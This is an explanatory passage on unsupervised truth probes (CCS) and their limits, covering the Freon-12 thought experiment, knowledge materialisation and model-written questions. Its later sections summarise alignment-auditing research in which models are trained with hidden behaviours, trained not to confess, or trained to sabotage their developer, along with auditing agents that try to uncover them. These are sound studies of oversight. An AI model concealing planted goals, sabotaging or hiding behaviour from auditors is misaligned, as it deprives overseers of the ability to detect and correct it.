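4. Train CCS or run the principal-component method on the result.

If the clusters separate "Banana" from "Shed", the troublesome feature is 1 for every "positive" text in the "Banana" cluster. Its mean there is also 1, so subtracting the mean leaves 0. The subtraction doesn't remove truth, which still varies within the cluster because some of its reviews are positive and others negative.

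On Mistral-7B this recovered much of the accuracy that the distractions had taken away:

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary means | Cluster means | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | Principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | Principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

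The method usually helped on the five other models too, though less with Alice's opinion than with random words. On Phi-2, it made the results with Alice's opinion worse. Laurito and colleagues also tested the default, literal and professor templates on another set of deceptive claims, and the method had almost no effect on the difference between the templates. They accept that it can't separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character the model simulates.

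Cluster normalisation works on distractions that are constant within a cluster, such as a word or a stated opinion. It fails for the Alice who dislikes companies. If the clustering puts all the company texts together, Alice's answer within that cluster is always the opposite of the correct one. Her answer therefore varies exactly as much as truth does, and subtracting averages cannot remove one and keep the other.

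The method can also remove truth by accident. Averaging the two texts in a pair hides which answer is correct only if nothing else in the activations reveals it. An enthusiastic review is enthusiastic in both texts, so its tone survives the averaging. If the algorithm put all the enthusiastic reviews into one cluster, "positive" would be the right answer for every review in it, and subtracting the means would remove truth just as it does in a badly unbalanced dataset. The IMDb results show that this didn't happen much there, though it may account for part of the gap between 77% and 94%. Laurito and colleagues say that the assumption that averaging hides the correct answer needs further study.

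Canavan and colleagues applied cluster normalisation to the GSM8K problems with a professor's answer, but it did not appreciably improve CCS or the principal-component method. One possible reason is that the professor gives a different number for each problem. The prompts would have to be grouped by which solution that number matches, and a clustering algorithm may never find that pattern. "Alice thinks it is positive" is easier to detect because the same words appear in half the prompts.

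### Many probes and a few easy labels

If the most prominent direction is the wrong one, a less prominent direction may still be right. Canavan and colleagues apply this idea in ensembles that add up the scores of 128 or 256 probes. The probes were random directions in some versions and the leading principal components in others.

Combining probes into an ensemble requires choosing the size and sign of each probe's weight. One approach that uses no labels adds the probes one at a time, giving a probe a weight of 1 if it agrees with the existing ensemble on more than half of the training examples and −1 if it does not. This stops the probes from cancelling one another out. But because the weights depend on agreement, a distraction that influences most of the probes will influence the ensemble as well.

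The other approach tests each probe on an easy task with known answers, such as judging which of two numbers is larger. A probe's weight rises steeply with its score on this task. One that ranks true statements above false ones 90% of the time gets about 55 times the weight of one that does so 50% of the time. A direction for political leaning should be useless for comparing numbers, so it should get little weight.

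Canavan and colleagues also trained a single probe to minimise a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard questions and a supervised loss on the easy, labelled ones. The CCS loss is meant to find what is prominent in the hard questions, and the easy labels are meant to exclude whatever is irrelevant to truth.

On LIAR, only ensembles of principal components followed factual correctness more closely than political leaning, which suggests that a useful direction was available beyond the first component. The ensembles and combinations also did better than other methods in some of the remaining tests, but none did so reliably. Rescaling the probes to keep the most variable ones from dominating the ensemble lowered its accuracy on the problems with a professor's answer.

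Even in principle, easy labeled questions also can't rule out every direction that tracks something other than truth. A direction for political leaning, or one that depends on a professor who isn't in the prompt, fails at comparing numbers. But a direction for what most people believe passes, because most people know that 7 is larger than 5. It gives different answers from a truth direction only where most people are wrong, and an easy set with reliable human labels contains no such questions.

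## Why only a posed proposition can be answered

Even if someone solved all of these problems and built a probe that always tracked what a model represents as true, CCS would still return one number for each pair of texts put through the model, and nothing for a claim that nobody had written down. A model could therefore contain important information that a perfect probe never revealed.

### The same readings from two different models

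Around 1930, chemists introduced a refrigerant called Freon-12, which was attractive because it was neither flammable nor very toxic. More than forty years later, in 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases of this kind destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Imagine that an engineer in 1930 already had a language model and a reliable probe, and consider three claims:

- A: Freon-12 is flammable.
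- B: Freon-12 boils below 0 °C.
- C: Freon-12 destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere.

The engineer writes contrast pairs for A and B, along with a batch of similar questions. C doesn't occur to her. Now compare two models that she might be using. Model 1 has worked out C from the chemistry in its training data and model 2 hasn't, but their activations are identical on every text she uses. If $S$ is the set of those texts, then

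$$\phi_1(x) = \phi_2(x) \ \text{for every } x \in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_1(x) = p_2(x) \ \text{for every } x \in S$$

The same is true if she trains a new probe on each model from the same starting weights. CCS computes the means, the loss and the final weights from the activations on $S$, so they are the same for each model.

| Claim | Did she write the pair? | Probability of "Yes", model 1 | Probability of "Yes", model 2 |
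|---|---|---|---|
| A: flammable | Yes | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| B: boils below 0 °C | Yes | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| C: destroys ozone | No | No reading (it would be 0.95) | No reading (it would be 0.50) |

Both models give correct answers to A and B, and nothing in these answers tells her which model knows about the ozone.

Real models that differ in what they know would probably differ at least slightly in their activations on every text. Reading about Freon-12 might even bring the ozone problem to the surface while model 1 processes A. But the argument doesn't need identical activations. The probe reduces thousands of numbers to a single weighted sum, so if the activations of the two models differ by some vector $u$ at right angles to the weights, the sum is unchanged:

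$$\theta^\top(\phi + u) = \theta^\top\phi + \theta^\top u = \theta^\top\phi$$

When each activation has 4,096 numbers, the vectors that can be added to it without changing the sum fill 4,095 dimensions. The activations for A could therefore contain information about C that doesn't affect the answer. A different kind of method might find that information.

The engineer could also deduce C if she learned from the probe that sunlight releases chlorine from Freon-12 at high altitude and that chlorine destroys ozone there. But she would already have to be thinking about ozone to ask those questions. The argument applies to any claim that doesn't follow from the answers she has.

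### Someone still has to write the new question

Burns and colleagues say that CCS produces a small probe that can answer new questions, and their transfer tests support this. If the engineer wrote a contrast pair for C, her existing probe would give different readings for the two models, without labels or further training, but she would still have to think of C to write the pair.

A model could not read every possible claim in a practical amount of time, even though a computer could in principle write them all. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives $10^{40}$ ten-word sequences. At a billion sequences a second, a model would need about $10^{31}$ seconds to read them, and the universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old.

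This is more practical within a narrow topic. Someone can write the template "Do these two substances react dangerously?" and have a program fill in every pair from a list of 1,000 substances, producing 499,500 questions. Suppose that 500 of the pairs are dangerous and that the probe is right 95% of the time on both dangerous and harmless pairs. It will find 475 of the dangerous pairs but also flag 24,950 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its warnings will be real. Even this optimistic figure assumes that the probe still works when nearly every answer in the batch is "No".

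### From unknown answers to missing concepts

People can be ignorant of something a model knows in several ways, and CCS helps with some much more than others.

| What people have | Example | Does CCS apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A question without an answer | Will a particular bank fail within a year? | Yes, if the model evaluates the claim |
| A topic without the right question | Which foods interfere with a new drug? | Only once someone names the food |
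| The words, but no suspicion of the topic | Freon-12 and ozone in 1930 | Only by luck, or through a very general question |
| No concept yet | Patterns in chess that players have never named | No |

CCS was designed for cases like the bank, where people can easily write "The bank will fail" and its negation but lack a trustworthy answer. Burns imagines a model trained to predict news articles from their publication dates, which might become better than any person at forecasting events. He says the 2022 experiments didn't recover any knowledge beyond what people have, and he blames a lack of good ways to test for it. One reader suggested collecting scientific statements that are undecided but likely to be settled soon, recording the probe's answers, and checking them later. This would at least test the probe on questions whose answers nobody knew when the questions were written.

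Even a well-studied topic like drug interactions can contain questions that nobody has asked. In 1989, researchers studying how alcohol affects people taking felodipine, a drug for high blood pressure, used grapefruit juice to hide the taste of the alcohol. They found by accident that the juice greatly raised the level of the drug in the blood. Pharmacologists already knew that some substances interfere with drugs, and every word in "grapefruit juice raises felodipine levels" was familiar. A template with a list of foods would have covered this question if someone had put grapefruit on the list.

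There was no list to fill in for Freon-12. Scientists knew about the ozone layer by 1930, so an engineer could have written C in ordinary language, but she had no reason to connect a refrigerator with the upper atmosphere. A template for testing refrigerants would have covered flammability, toxicity and pressure, but not effects on ozone.

Chess offers an example of knowledge that people might not have words for. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human supervision. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) describes a method that extracts new chess concepts from the program's activations as vectors. A short commentary, *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero*, explains that the researchers used contrast pairs to find these vectors, and that grandmasters can improve by watching AlphaZero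 play in situations where the concepts matter.

CCS and the AlphaZero method both find directions by comparing pairs. But AlphaZero doesn't read text, so its pairs can't consist of a sentence and its negation. Players learn the concepts from examples of play instead of from a true-or-false answer. Until players have a name for a new concept, they can't write claims that use it, so there is no sentence to give to a CCS probe.

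### A question that covers many causes

A very general question can cover a problem that nobody suspects. The engineer could have written "Freon-12 causes serious harm that its makers have overlooked." CCS can be applied to this proposition because it has two opposite answers, and a confident "Yes" from model 1 would have been extremely valuable.

The answer wouldn't tell her what the harm was. She would have to narrow it down with further questions, such as whether it affects the people who use refrigerators or happens outdoors. If each question halves the possibilities, twenty questions could pick out one harm from about a million. But if each answer is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is about 12%. She would also have to think of categories that divide the possibilities well, which is hard for harms of an unfamiliar kind.

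The general question is also harder for the model to evaluate. Evaluating A requires retrieving one property of one gas. Evaluating "causes serious harm that its makers have overlooked" requires searching everything the model has learned about the gas and comparing the result with what its makers know, all while processing a single sentence. The questions in the 2022 datasets were instead about a particular review, passage or story, and most of the relevant material was in the model's input.

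General questions are easier to use when people know which outcome they care about. In the best-known example from the literature on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), someone keeps a diamond in a vault and has a system that is excellent at predicting what the security cameras will show. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up by the Alignment Research Center to the original report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, describes the aim as distinguishing predictions where the diamond stays in the vault from those where it only appears to stay because somebody tampers with the cameras or leaves a fake in its place.

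The owner knows from the start that she needs to ask whether the diamond is still there. She doesn't need to imagine every way of stealing it, because any successful theft makes the answer "No". One posed proposition therefore covers many causes she hasn't thought of, including methods of theft that no person would understand. This makes her problem much more tractable than the engineer's, but the proposition covers only the outcome she named. If the thief left the diamond and copied documents from the same vault, a truthful answer about the diamond would be "Yes", and the owner would learn nothing about the documents.

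The example also shows that people can choose a question in advance and still lack a method for reading the answer. The system is meant to predict camera images, which it can do without connecting its predictions to the sentence "The diamond is in the vault."

### The model has to work out the answer

Besides the right question, CCS depends on two conditions from Burns and colleagues. The model must be able to evaluate the claim, and it must actually do so while reading the text.

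A model lacks the required ability if it has no way to tell whether the claim is true. No model can judge "There are seven coins in my pocket" from the sentence alone. Many failures will be less obvious, such as when the claim is about a local election that the training data barely mentions.

The model must also evaluate the claim, a requirement that is easier to overlook. Consider "4,817 × 3,926 = 18,911,542", which is true. A model may be able to confirm this by writing out the multiplication step by step. But CCS takes the activations at the end of the text after the model has read it once, so any calculation must happen within the model's layers during that reading. Canavan and colleagues likewise had every method in their comparison judge each statement without a written chain of reasoning. A model that can work out the answer in writing may therefore have nothing in its activations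 for the probe to find.

A labelled probe can show that something is missing but not which requirement the model failed to meet. Poulis and colleagues' labelled probe did little better than guessing on sums with three operations. The model may have been unable to do the sums, may not have done them while reading, or may have stored the result in a form that a linear probe can't read. If the model got the sums right when allowed to write out its working, that would rule out the first explanation.

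This check isn't available for a question that nobody can answer, because there are no labels to train the comparison probe or mark the written answer. The user has to assume that the model processes the new question as it processed easier ones. That assumption is weakest for the hardest questions, which are most likely to need several steps of reasoning.

A model is also trained to predict the next word, so it has little need to evaluate the truth of everything it reads. Knowing whether a sentence in a novel is true, for example, usually doesn't help with prediction. Phrasing the text as a question with a proposed answer may lead the model to evaluate it, which is one reason wording matters. The model may never evaluate a claim mentioned in passing in a text about something else.

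### Knowledge without language

Burns raises a more serious version of this problem for models with more knowledge than people. Such a model might have detailed knowledge of the world without representing whether a given English sentence is true. He compares it to MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess without being told the rules. MuZero's knowledge of these games exceeds any person's, but it isn't connected to language, so no one can give MuZero the sentence "White's left side is weak" and get an answer.

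He is nevertheless optimistic about language models. He imagines a prompt that lists questions too hard for any person, each with its correct answer, followed by a new question of the same kind. A model that predicts text well should expect the next answer to be correct too, so if it knows that answer in any reasonable sense, it should give it.

In Burns's argument, a model imitating a speaker needs to track whether the answers so far have been correct, because their accuracy indicates what sort of speaker it is imitating. Burns compares truth to sentiment. Models represent the sentiment of a review because a favourable opening makes certain later words more likely, and recognising a truthful speaker helps them predict text in the same way. If models don't track truth by default, developers could write a prompt that makes a truthful, superhuman speaker a realistic possibility. Burns also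 thinks it should be easier to get a model to consider whether a sentence is true than to get it to say so, and a probe only needs the model to consider it.

The correct answers in the first step are hypothetical, since no person has them. Burns uses them to argue that a model would have a reason to represent truth, so he doesn't need to obtain them. His fallback, changing the prompt, is easier to test, but the results would again depend on wording.

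One reader, who had worked on the same problem, agreed with the prediction about prompts but was more doubtful about what follows from it. A model can use what it knows to choose the best next word without storing "this is true" in any simple form. The reader thought the important question was how easily a probe could find the truth compared with whatever answer scores best in training. The reader thought it more likely than not that truth is simple enough, at least for some time after models surpass people. Burns gave his own, somewhat broader hypothesis a probability of about 75% to 80%.

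The reader was most concerned about models whose beliefs aren't anchored to human writing, and wanted to see whether such methods work on Go programs that have never trained on sentences. Burns agreed and said he was working on such problems. Go would be a much harder test than film reviews. A Go program may judge a position better than any professional, but someone would have to replace the contrast pair. They could perhaps compare positions that differ in one respect, but in choosing that respect they would again be posing a question.

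If Burns's argument succeeds, it shows that a model will evaluate the superhuman questions people ask it. But the argument starts from a list of questions, so it doesn't show how anyone would come to ask about ozone.

### Questions with no settled answer

CCS also assumes that a posed question has an answer. Burns and colleagues restrict the method to questions with a "well-defined answer", and the training objective depends on this restriction. The confidence loss penalises a probe for outputting 0.5, so training pushes it towards a definite answer even when the question has none.

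Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to test what happens when a dataset mixes both kinds of question. They combined solutions to GSM8K problems with political value claims that were typically liberal or conservative. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect solutions very low scores, and political claims scores in between.

They measured how well each method ranked the mathematical solutions, and also its "relative confidence", the share of the variation in the scores that comes from the mathematics when both parts of the dataset have equal weight. If the two parts have the same average score, this share is

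$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{mathematics})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{mathematics}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{politics})}$$

A method that scored correct solutions at 1, incorrect solutions at −1 and every political claim at 0 would have a relative confidence of 100%. A method whose scores were as spread out on political claims as on solutions would have a relative confidence of 50%.

Some of the methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time. But every unsupervised method, and every method trained on easy labelled questions, had a relative confidence below 60%, which means their scores were spread almost as widely on political values as on arithmetic. At 60%, the variance of the mathematics scores is 1.5 times that of the political scores, so the typical distance from the average is only about 22% greater for mathematics.

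Philosophers who think value claims can be true or false may object to calling these questions impossible. The result is still worrying on their view, because a model should be less certain about a disputed political principle than about a child's arithmetic problem. A better objection is that the mixture is artificial. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge this and note that some methods ended up separating the examples by source dataset. In ordinary use, vague or unanswerable questions would be mixed with similar-looking answerable ones, which could make them easier or harder to handle.

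The test matters most for the questions CCS was designed to answer, which are those nobody can check. These results suggest that a probe could give a confident "Yes" to such a question even if the model had no answer, so a user may be wrong to treat the confidence as a sign that the model has one. They also make it harder to use Burns's proposal for recognising a feature that tracks human opinion, because the proposal relies on that feature giving a probability near 50% where people have no view.

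### Sampling answers and filtering them

Many questions people care about, such as "What are the dangers of Freon-12?", have no fixed pair of answers. Burns suggests sampling several answers and filtering them with the probe, which turns such a question into a series of yes-or-no questions.

Sampling propositions from the model can loosen this limit when people know the topic but not the right question. The engineer supplies the topic, and the model writes the propositions. If it writes "Freon-12 destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere", the probe can evaluate a claim that she would never have thought of.

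The filter can only keep what the model writes, however. If each sample has a probability $q$ of containing the right claim, the chance that at least one of $n$ samples contains it is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

A hundred samples give a 63% chance of seeing a claim that turns up in 1% of samples, but even a thousand give less than a 10% chance of seeing one that turns up once in 10,000. Gekhman and colleagues showed that this can be a real obstacle. Their internal score ranked some right answers first even though the model hadn't produced them in repeated attempts. The researchers had to supply these answers, because filtering the model's own samples would not have found them.

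Rare answers are also hard to pick out once they appear. The filter that Bao and colleagues used on trivia answers let through about two thirds of the wrong ones. If only 1% of the answers had been correct, about 1.4% of those it let through would have been correct. A filter needs to be much more accurate when the right answers are rare, and an unsuspected danger is likely to be rare in the model's output, since a model trained on human writing will mostly list the dangers that people write about.

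Filtering also can't detect omissions. Suppose the model answers that leaking gas could displace the air in a small room. This is true, so the answer passes, and the engineer may conclude that her list of dangers is complete. The probe judges whether each statement is true, so it can't show that a more important one is missing. Burns's alternative, training a model to write useful answers that pass the probe, would have the same problem, because people can't mark an answer down for leaving out the ozone layer if they don't know it belongs there.

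Training a model against the probe adds another risk. Another reader pointed out that a method which relies on convenient properties of current networks may not hold up under such training, because the training would reward any false statement that the probe accepts. Burns agreed that his proposal wasn't yet robust enough for that. He thought a system that answers questions truthfully when nobody is training against it would still be valuable, and that it could help in building something more robust. Choosing the highest-scoring of many samples creates a milder form of the same risk, since a larger set of samples is more likely to include a false statement that the probe accepts.

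## Letting a model write the questions

After sampling a batch of claims and filtering them with her probe, the engineer with the refrigerant could let a model use the results to decide what to ask next. Research groups have built several parts of such a system, but in every case people still supplied something that limited what the search could find, such as a topic, a starting instruction or a standard for what counts as interesting.

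### One round of the search

The complete procedure is a loop:

1. One model, the generator, writes a batch of claims about a topic.
2. A program turns each claim into a contrast pair ending in "True" and "False".
3. The model under study, which can be the generator itself, reads both texts, and the probe gives the claim a probability.
4. Somebody picks out the surprising results.
5. The generator receives these with a request for more claims like them, and the loop starts again.

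The second step is easy. The third inherits the problems of earlier sections, since the probe may track something more prominent than truth, and nobody can balance a batch of generated claims without knowing which ones are true. The fourth needs a definition of "surprising". One candidate is the distance between the probe's probability for a claim $c$ and the probability $e(c)$ that well-informed people would give it:

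$$s(c) = |p(c) - e(c)|$$

The engineer could write down her own $e(c)$ for a hundred claims, but for a million she would need a model to imitate a chemist of 1930. Whether a claim counted as surprising would then depend on the model's imitation.

This distance is also large whenever the probe is confidently wrong, so selecting the most surprising claims also selects the probe's errors. If real finds are rare, false alarms will far outnumber them, as with the dangerous pairs of substances. Keeping only the claims that three independent probes flagged would reduce a false-alarm rate of 5% to about 0.01%. But Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and the principal-component method agree more often than independent methods would, so real probes would filter out fewer errors.

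A false claim that gets through also affects the next round, because the generator will write more claims like it. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) describes methods that let the model choose the direction, relying on its "intrinsic notion of interestingness" to construct the next proposal. A person no longer has to make that choice, but the model presumably gets its sense of what is interesting from human writing, so it might overlook the same connections that people do.

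### What twenty answers can separate

Twenty yes-or-no answers can form about a million different patterns ($2^{20}$), but two possibilities that give the same answer to every question remain indistinguishable.

Suppose all twenty questions are about whether Freon-12's boiling point is below 0 °C, −5 °C, −10 °C and so on. Once one answer is "No", all the later ones must be "No", so only 21 patterns of answers can occur. In general, $k$ nested questions like these separate $k + 1$ possibilities, and only questions whose answers can vary freely separate $2^k$.

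Even twenty questions whose answers vary freely can miss an important property. If the questions cover topics such as fire, poisoning, corrosion and pressure, a gas that destroys ozone will get the same twenty answers as an otherwise identical gas that doesn't. To tell them apart, the engineer needs to ask about ozone. The party game Twenty Questions works because the players already know what kinds of things the answer might be.

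Wrong answers are easier to deal with, at least in theory. If each answer is right 90% of the time, asking every question in five different wordings and taking the majority answer would raise the chance of getting all twenty right from 12% to about 84%. This takes 100 questions and assumes that the errors are independent, but a probe that gets one wording wrong will probably get the others wrong too.

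### Listing what a model will state

Researchers can also try to write out everything a model will state, instead of narrowing down a list of possibilities. Yujia Hu and co-authors did this with GPT-4o-mini in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024). They first asked the model for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, written as triples such as (France, capital, Paris), and then asked about each new name in its answers. This took 27 hours, cost $3,500, and produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities, using 567,000 different relations.

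A program that combined the same entities and relations blindly would produce far more:

$$2{,}900{,}000 \times 567{,}000 \times 2{,}900{,}000 \approx 4.8 \times 10^{18}$$

At the same price, about $35 per million claims, writing them all down would cost about $165 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. Letting a model select the claims worth stating makes the list affordable, but that selection also determines what the list leaves out.

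The result contains many errors. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) describes a later run with GPT-4.1 that cost $14,136 and took 18 days. It produced 100 million triples, and about 75% of a random sample were correct.

Hu and co-authors stopped their run at a fixed depth, so it didn't show whether such a list ever ends. Giordano and Razniewski (2025) tested this on narrow topics in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*. With GPT-4.1-mini, all ten of their standard runs on ancient Babylon ended on their own after about three hours and produced an average of 1,670 named entities. Llama 4 Scout was still running after 96 hours and had produced 440,000. Many of these were invented or, like Iraq's central bank, which dates from 1947, irrelevant to ancient Babylon.

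The parts of the list that might contain something new are also the least stable. Giordano and Razniewski compared repeated runs and checked how often a name from one had a close match in another. In the Babylon runs, 72% of the best-known quarter of names had a match, compared with 49% of names that don't appear in Wikidata, a large public database. Someone looking for knowledge that people lack would start with claims missing from human databases, but these are more likely to change from run to run and may well be inventions.

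Somebody would have to search even a complete and accurate list. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) puts 38.4 million triples into a database with a query language, so one line of code can replace thousands of prompts. A user can find the most common kinds of entity, or the entity with the most names (the United States, with 128). But a query for dangers that nobody has noticed would require a record of what people have noticed, which the triples don't contain. The engineer would again have to think of ozone, or read until she found it.

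### Model-written tests and critiques

Language models have written questions for other purposes since at least 2022. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Ethan Perez and co-authors used models to write 154 sets of test questions. One finding was that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinion back to them. The researchers still decided which behaviours to test for.

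Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to point out flaws in summaries. In one experiment, people wrote summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot, and others tried to find as many problems as they could. The second group found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when shown eight model-written critiques. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms made with this help valid, compared with 73% of those made without it, so the critiques didn't just encourage people to complain more.

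Most of the models' critiques were about something missing from the summary. In one example, a summary gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that it should mention that the setting is a video game. Filtering with a truth probe would miss this sort of omission.

However, the task was much narrower than the engineer's. The model had the passage in its input, and a person had chosen both the passage and the aspect to summarise, so an omission was anything in the passage that was missing from the summary. The model had also learned what counts as a flaw from human-written critiques in its training data, but no such text exists for the dangers of a new gas.

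### Auditors that choose their own questions

More recent systems give a model much more freedom to choose the questions. In alignment auditing, investigators look for behaviour in a model that its developers didn't intend or don't know about. The investigator is increasingly another model, which questions the target model, chooses each follow-up and reports its findings. Most of these agents judge the target by its output, but they still face the engineer's problem that nobody has told them which question matters.

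In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent that writes its own questions can identify a behaviour planted in a model. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as a bias against AI regulation, and then trained them further not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could use up to 25,000 tokens before it had to make ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. The agent could always chat with the target model, and in some runs it also had an extra tool.

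| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Reports from a standard set of audits | 30.9% |
| Helper model writes many openings for the target's reply | 51.6% |
| Helper model writes many prompts that make the target play the user | 53.2% |
| Helper model writes many plain texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

All three tools that used a helper model did much better than chat alone. When the agent had to write the same kinds of prompt without the helper, it succeeded about 35% of the time, so the improvement came from having many varied prompts. Tools that read the target's activations helped with some models, but less than the best prompting tools did.

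A success rate of 58% with ten guesses is respectable, but the agent knew that there was a planted behaviour to find. In ordinary use, an auditor also has to decide whether anything is wrong at all. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent had to make that decision. They identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

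Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy and coming up with the right one is hard. Agents sometimes failed to do so even with good evidence. One model's planted behaviour was to become more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The audit reports described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

### Where the auditors' questions come from

The reports in the second row of the table came from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source tool. A researcher writes a seed instruction for an auditor model, such as to pose as a hospital administrator and leave a revealing memo where the target model will find it. The auditor builds the scenario and talks to the target, and a judge model scores the conversation on 36 scales. Anthropic released 111 seeds with the first version. The company says current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios or research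 directions from scratch, but good at producing variations once a person has framed the task.

The choice of seeds affects what agents find, and supplied questions can displace better ones that the agents would have asked themselves. With the Petri reports, Sheshadri's agents were better at finding models that defer to users even when the users are wrong (41 of 64 runs, against 17 without the reports), but worse at finding models that withhold information to protect animals (37 of 64, against 60). Agents that read the reports asked the target about a third as many questions of their own, and often used these to pursue ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation, that agents without the reports almost never raised.

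The obvious response is to write more seed scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a later version, has more than 170. These scenarios matter in practice because Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. *AlphaPetri*, a proposal to automate seed writing, reports that its seeds matched human-written ones in a small pilot. The pilot is weak evidence, as the proposal more or less acknowledges by asking for partners to run a proper test.

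People also decide what the judge should look for. Petri's scales include one for "misaligned behavior", a deliberate catch-all for anything that might need attention. This scale doesn't require anyone to predict what will go wrong, but its scores depend heavily on the judge. Anthropic found that one judge model, o4-mini, tended to give either the lowest or the highest possible score and underrated worrying conversations. A judge also sees only the conversations that the seeds produced.

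### "Is there something important I have not asked about?"

A catch-all question could in principle replace all the others. Its contrast pair is easy to write, but making the answer informative is much harder.

The question is about the world, and its literal answer is almost always "Yes", because nobody has asked about everything important. In the example of the two models, only model 1 knows about the ozone, but both could correctly answer "Yes", because most new products have effects that their makers haven't considered. The engineer therefore couldn't tell from the answer which model she had.

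Information theory gives a way to measure this. A reliable "Yes" that had probability $P$ beforehand provides $-\log_2 P$ bits of information. Singling out one possibility among a million takes about 20 bits. The probabilities in this table are only illustrative.

| Question | Chance of "Yes" beforehand | Information in a "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Is there something important I have not asked about? | 99% | 0.01 bits |
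| Does Freon-12 have a serious danger other than fire, poisoning and pressure? | 50% | 1 bit |
| Does Freon-12 damage something in the upper atmosphere? | 5% | 4.3 bits |

To learn more from a "Yes", she has to put more into the question. The second version is a reasonable compromise. It lists what she has already considered, which the model couldn't otherwise know, and limits the topic to one gas. She would still have to say what counts as serious.

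CCS can't answer even this version on its own, because it needs a batch of similar questions with a mixture of answers. She could make the batch from a reference book of chemicals. For half the substances, the question would list every danger the book gives for that substance, so the answer is "No". For the other half, it would leave one out, so the answer is "Yes". To keep the probe from just measuring the length of the list, she could replace the missing danger with a harmless property.

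This gives a balanced set, but "No" is correct only if the book is complete. A probe that passed the test might only detect whether a list matches what people have written about a substance. For Freon-12 in 1930, a list that matched everything in print would have left out damage to the ozone layer, and the probe would have wrongly answered "No".

Saunders and colleagues tested a narrower catch-all question with better-defined answers. They trained their models to say whether a summary contained any flaw and to describe it. They found no clear sign that larger models were closing the gap between recognising a flawed answer and explaining what was wrong with it. They infer that the models had relevant knowledge missing from their critiques. The models date from 2022, and the gap may be different in current ones. If it persists, the engineer could get a correct "Yes" from a model that can't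 tell her what she has missed.

### What a generator leaves out

The main objection to letting a model write the questions is that it may omit exactly the topics people need to know about. The model may not represent that knowledge in words, as with chess patterns that players have never named, or its training may have taught it not to raise the subject.

In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) show how much models leave out even on ordinary topics. They asked 20 models to state everything they knew about each of 500 subjects, then compared the answers with facts from Wikipedia and other websites. No model stated more than 35% of these facts. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score and stated about 26%. The sources supported about 67% of its claims.

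The models surely lacked some of the missing facts, and they may have left out others as too trivial. But they also seem to have withheld some facts they could have stated. When Claude Opus 4.6 used more reasoning effort, the share of facts it stated rose from 17% to 31%, and the number of subjects for which it returned nothing fell from 90 to 15. In another test, GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, but for at most 16 of 100 subjects of any other kind. Giordano and Razniewski suggest that it deliberately abstained, perhaps because of its safety training. Asking for longer lists helped only a little and made GPT-5.4's claims less accurate.

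Drawing many samples is one reply to the objection, but its benefits are limited. Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to each of their factual questions and used their internal score to select the best, which improved accuracy by 12% relative to the model's default answer. They estimate that a further 40% improvement was out of reach because the right answer never appeared among the samples. For one model's answers to questions about authors, the last 200 samples added only 0.003 to the total probability that the samples covered.

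Using a separate model to write the questions is more promising, because that model doesn't need to have learned the answers. A model that had never been trained on a link between Freon-12 and ozone could still write a question about each part of the environment. It also wouldn't share whatever training had made the target model avoid a subject. The success of the helper models in AuditBench supports this.

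An AuditBench result shows that a model's own output can also suggest the missing question. Some of the targets gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Agents that could only chat with the target rarely discovered this, because they had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. But when the target had to write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they worked there. Agents that saw these users then asked the right questions, and found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model. The target probably wrote such users because its training data contained them, so a model might not produce similar clues about something it had worked out on its own.

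Neither reply was enough for the most resistant targets, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then undergone training that explicitly penalised confessions. The average success rate across all the tools was 22%, and none beat chat alone by more than about two percentage points.

### Generated questions and a probe

A probe might help when the target model has learned to withhold information. If a separate generator produces the right claim, the target only has to process it, and the probe could detect from the target's activations that the claim is true, even if the target would answer that it is false. This is the strongest reason to combine model-generated claims with probing. However, no published study appears to have had a model propose claims that nobody had asked about and then scored them with a truth probe trained without labels, such as CCS.

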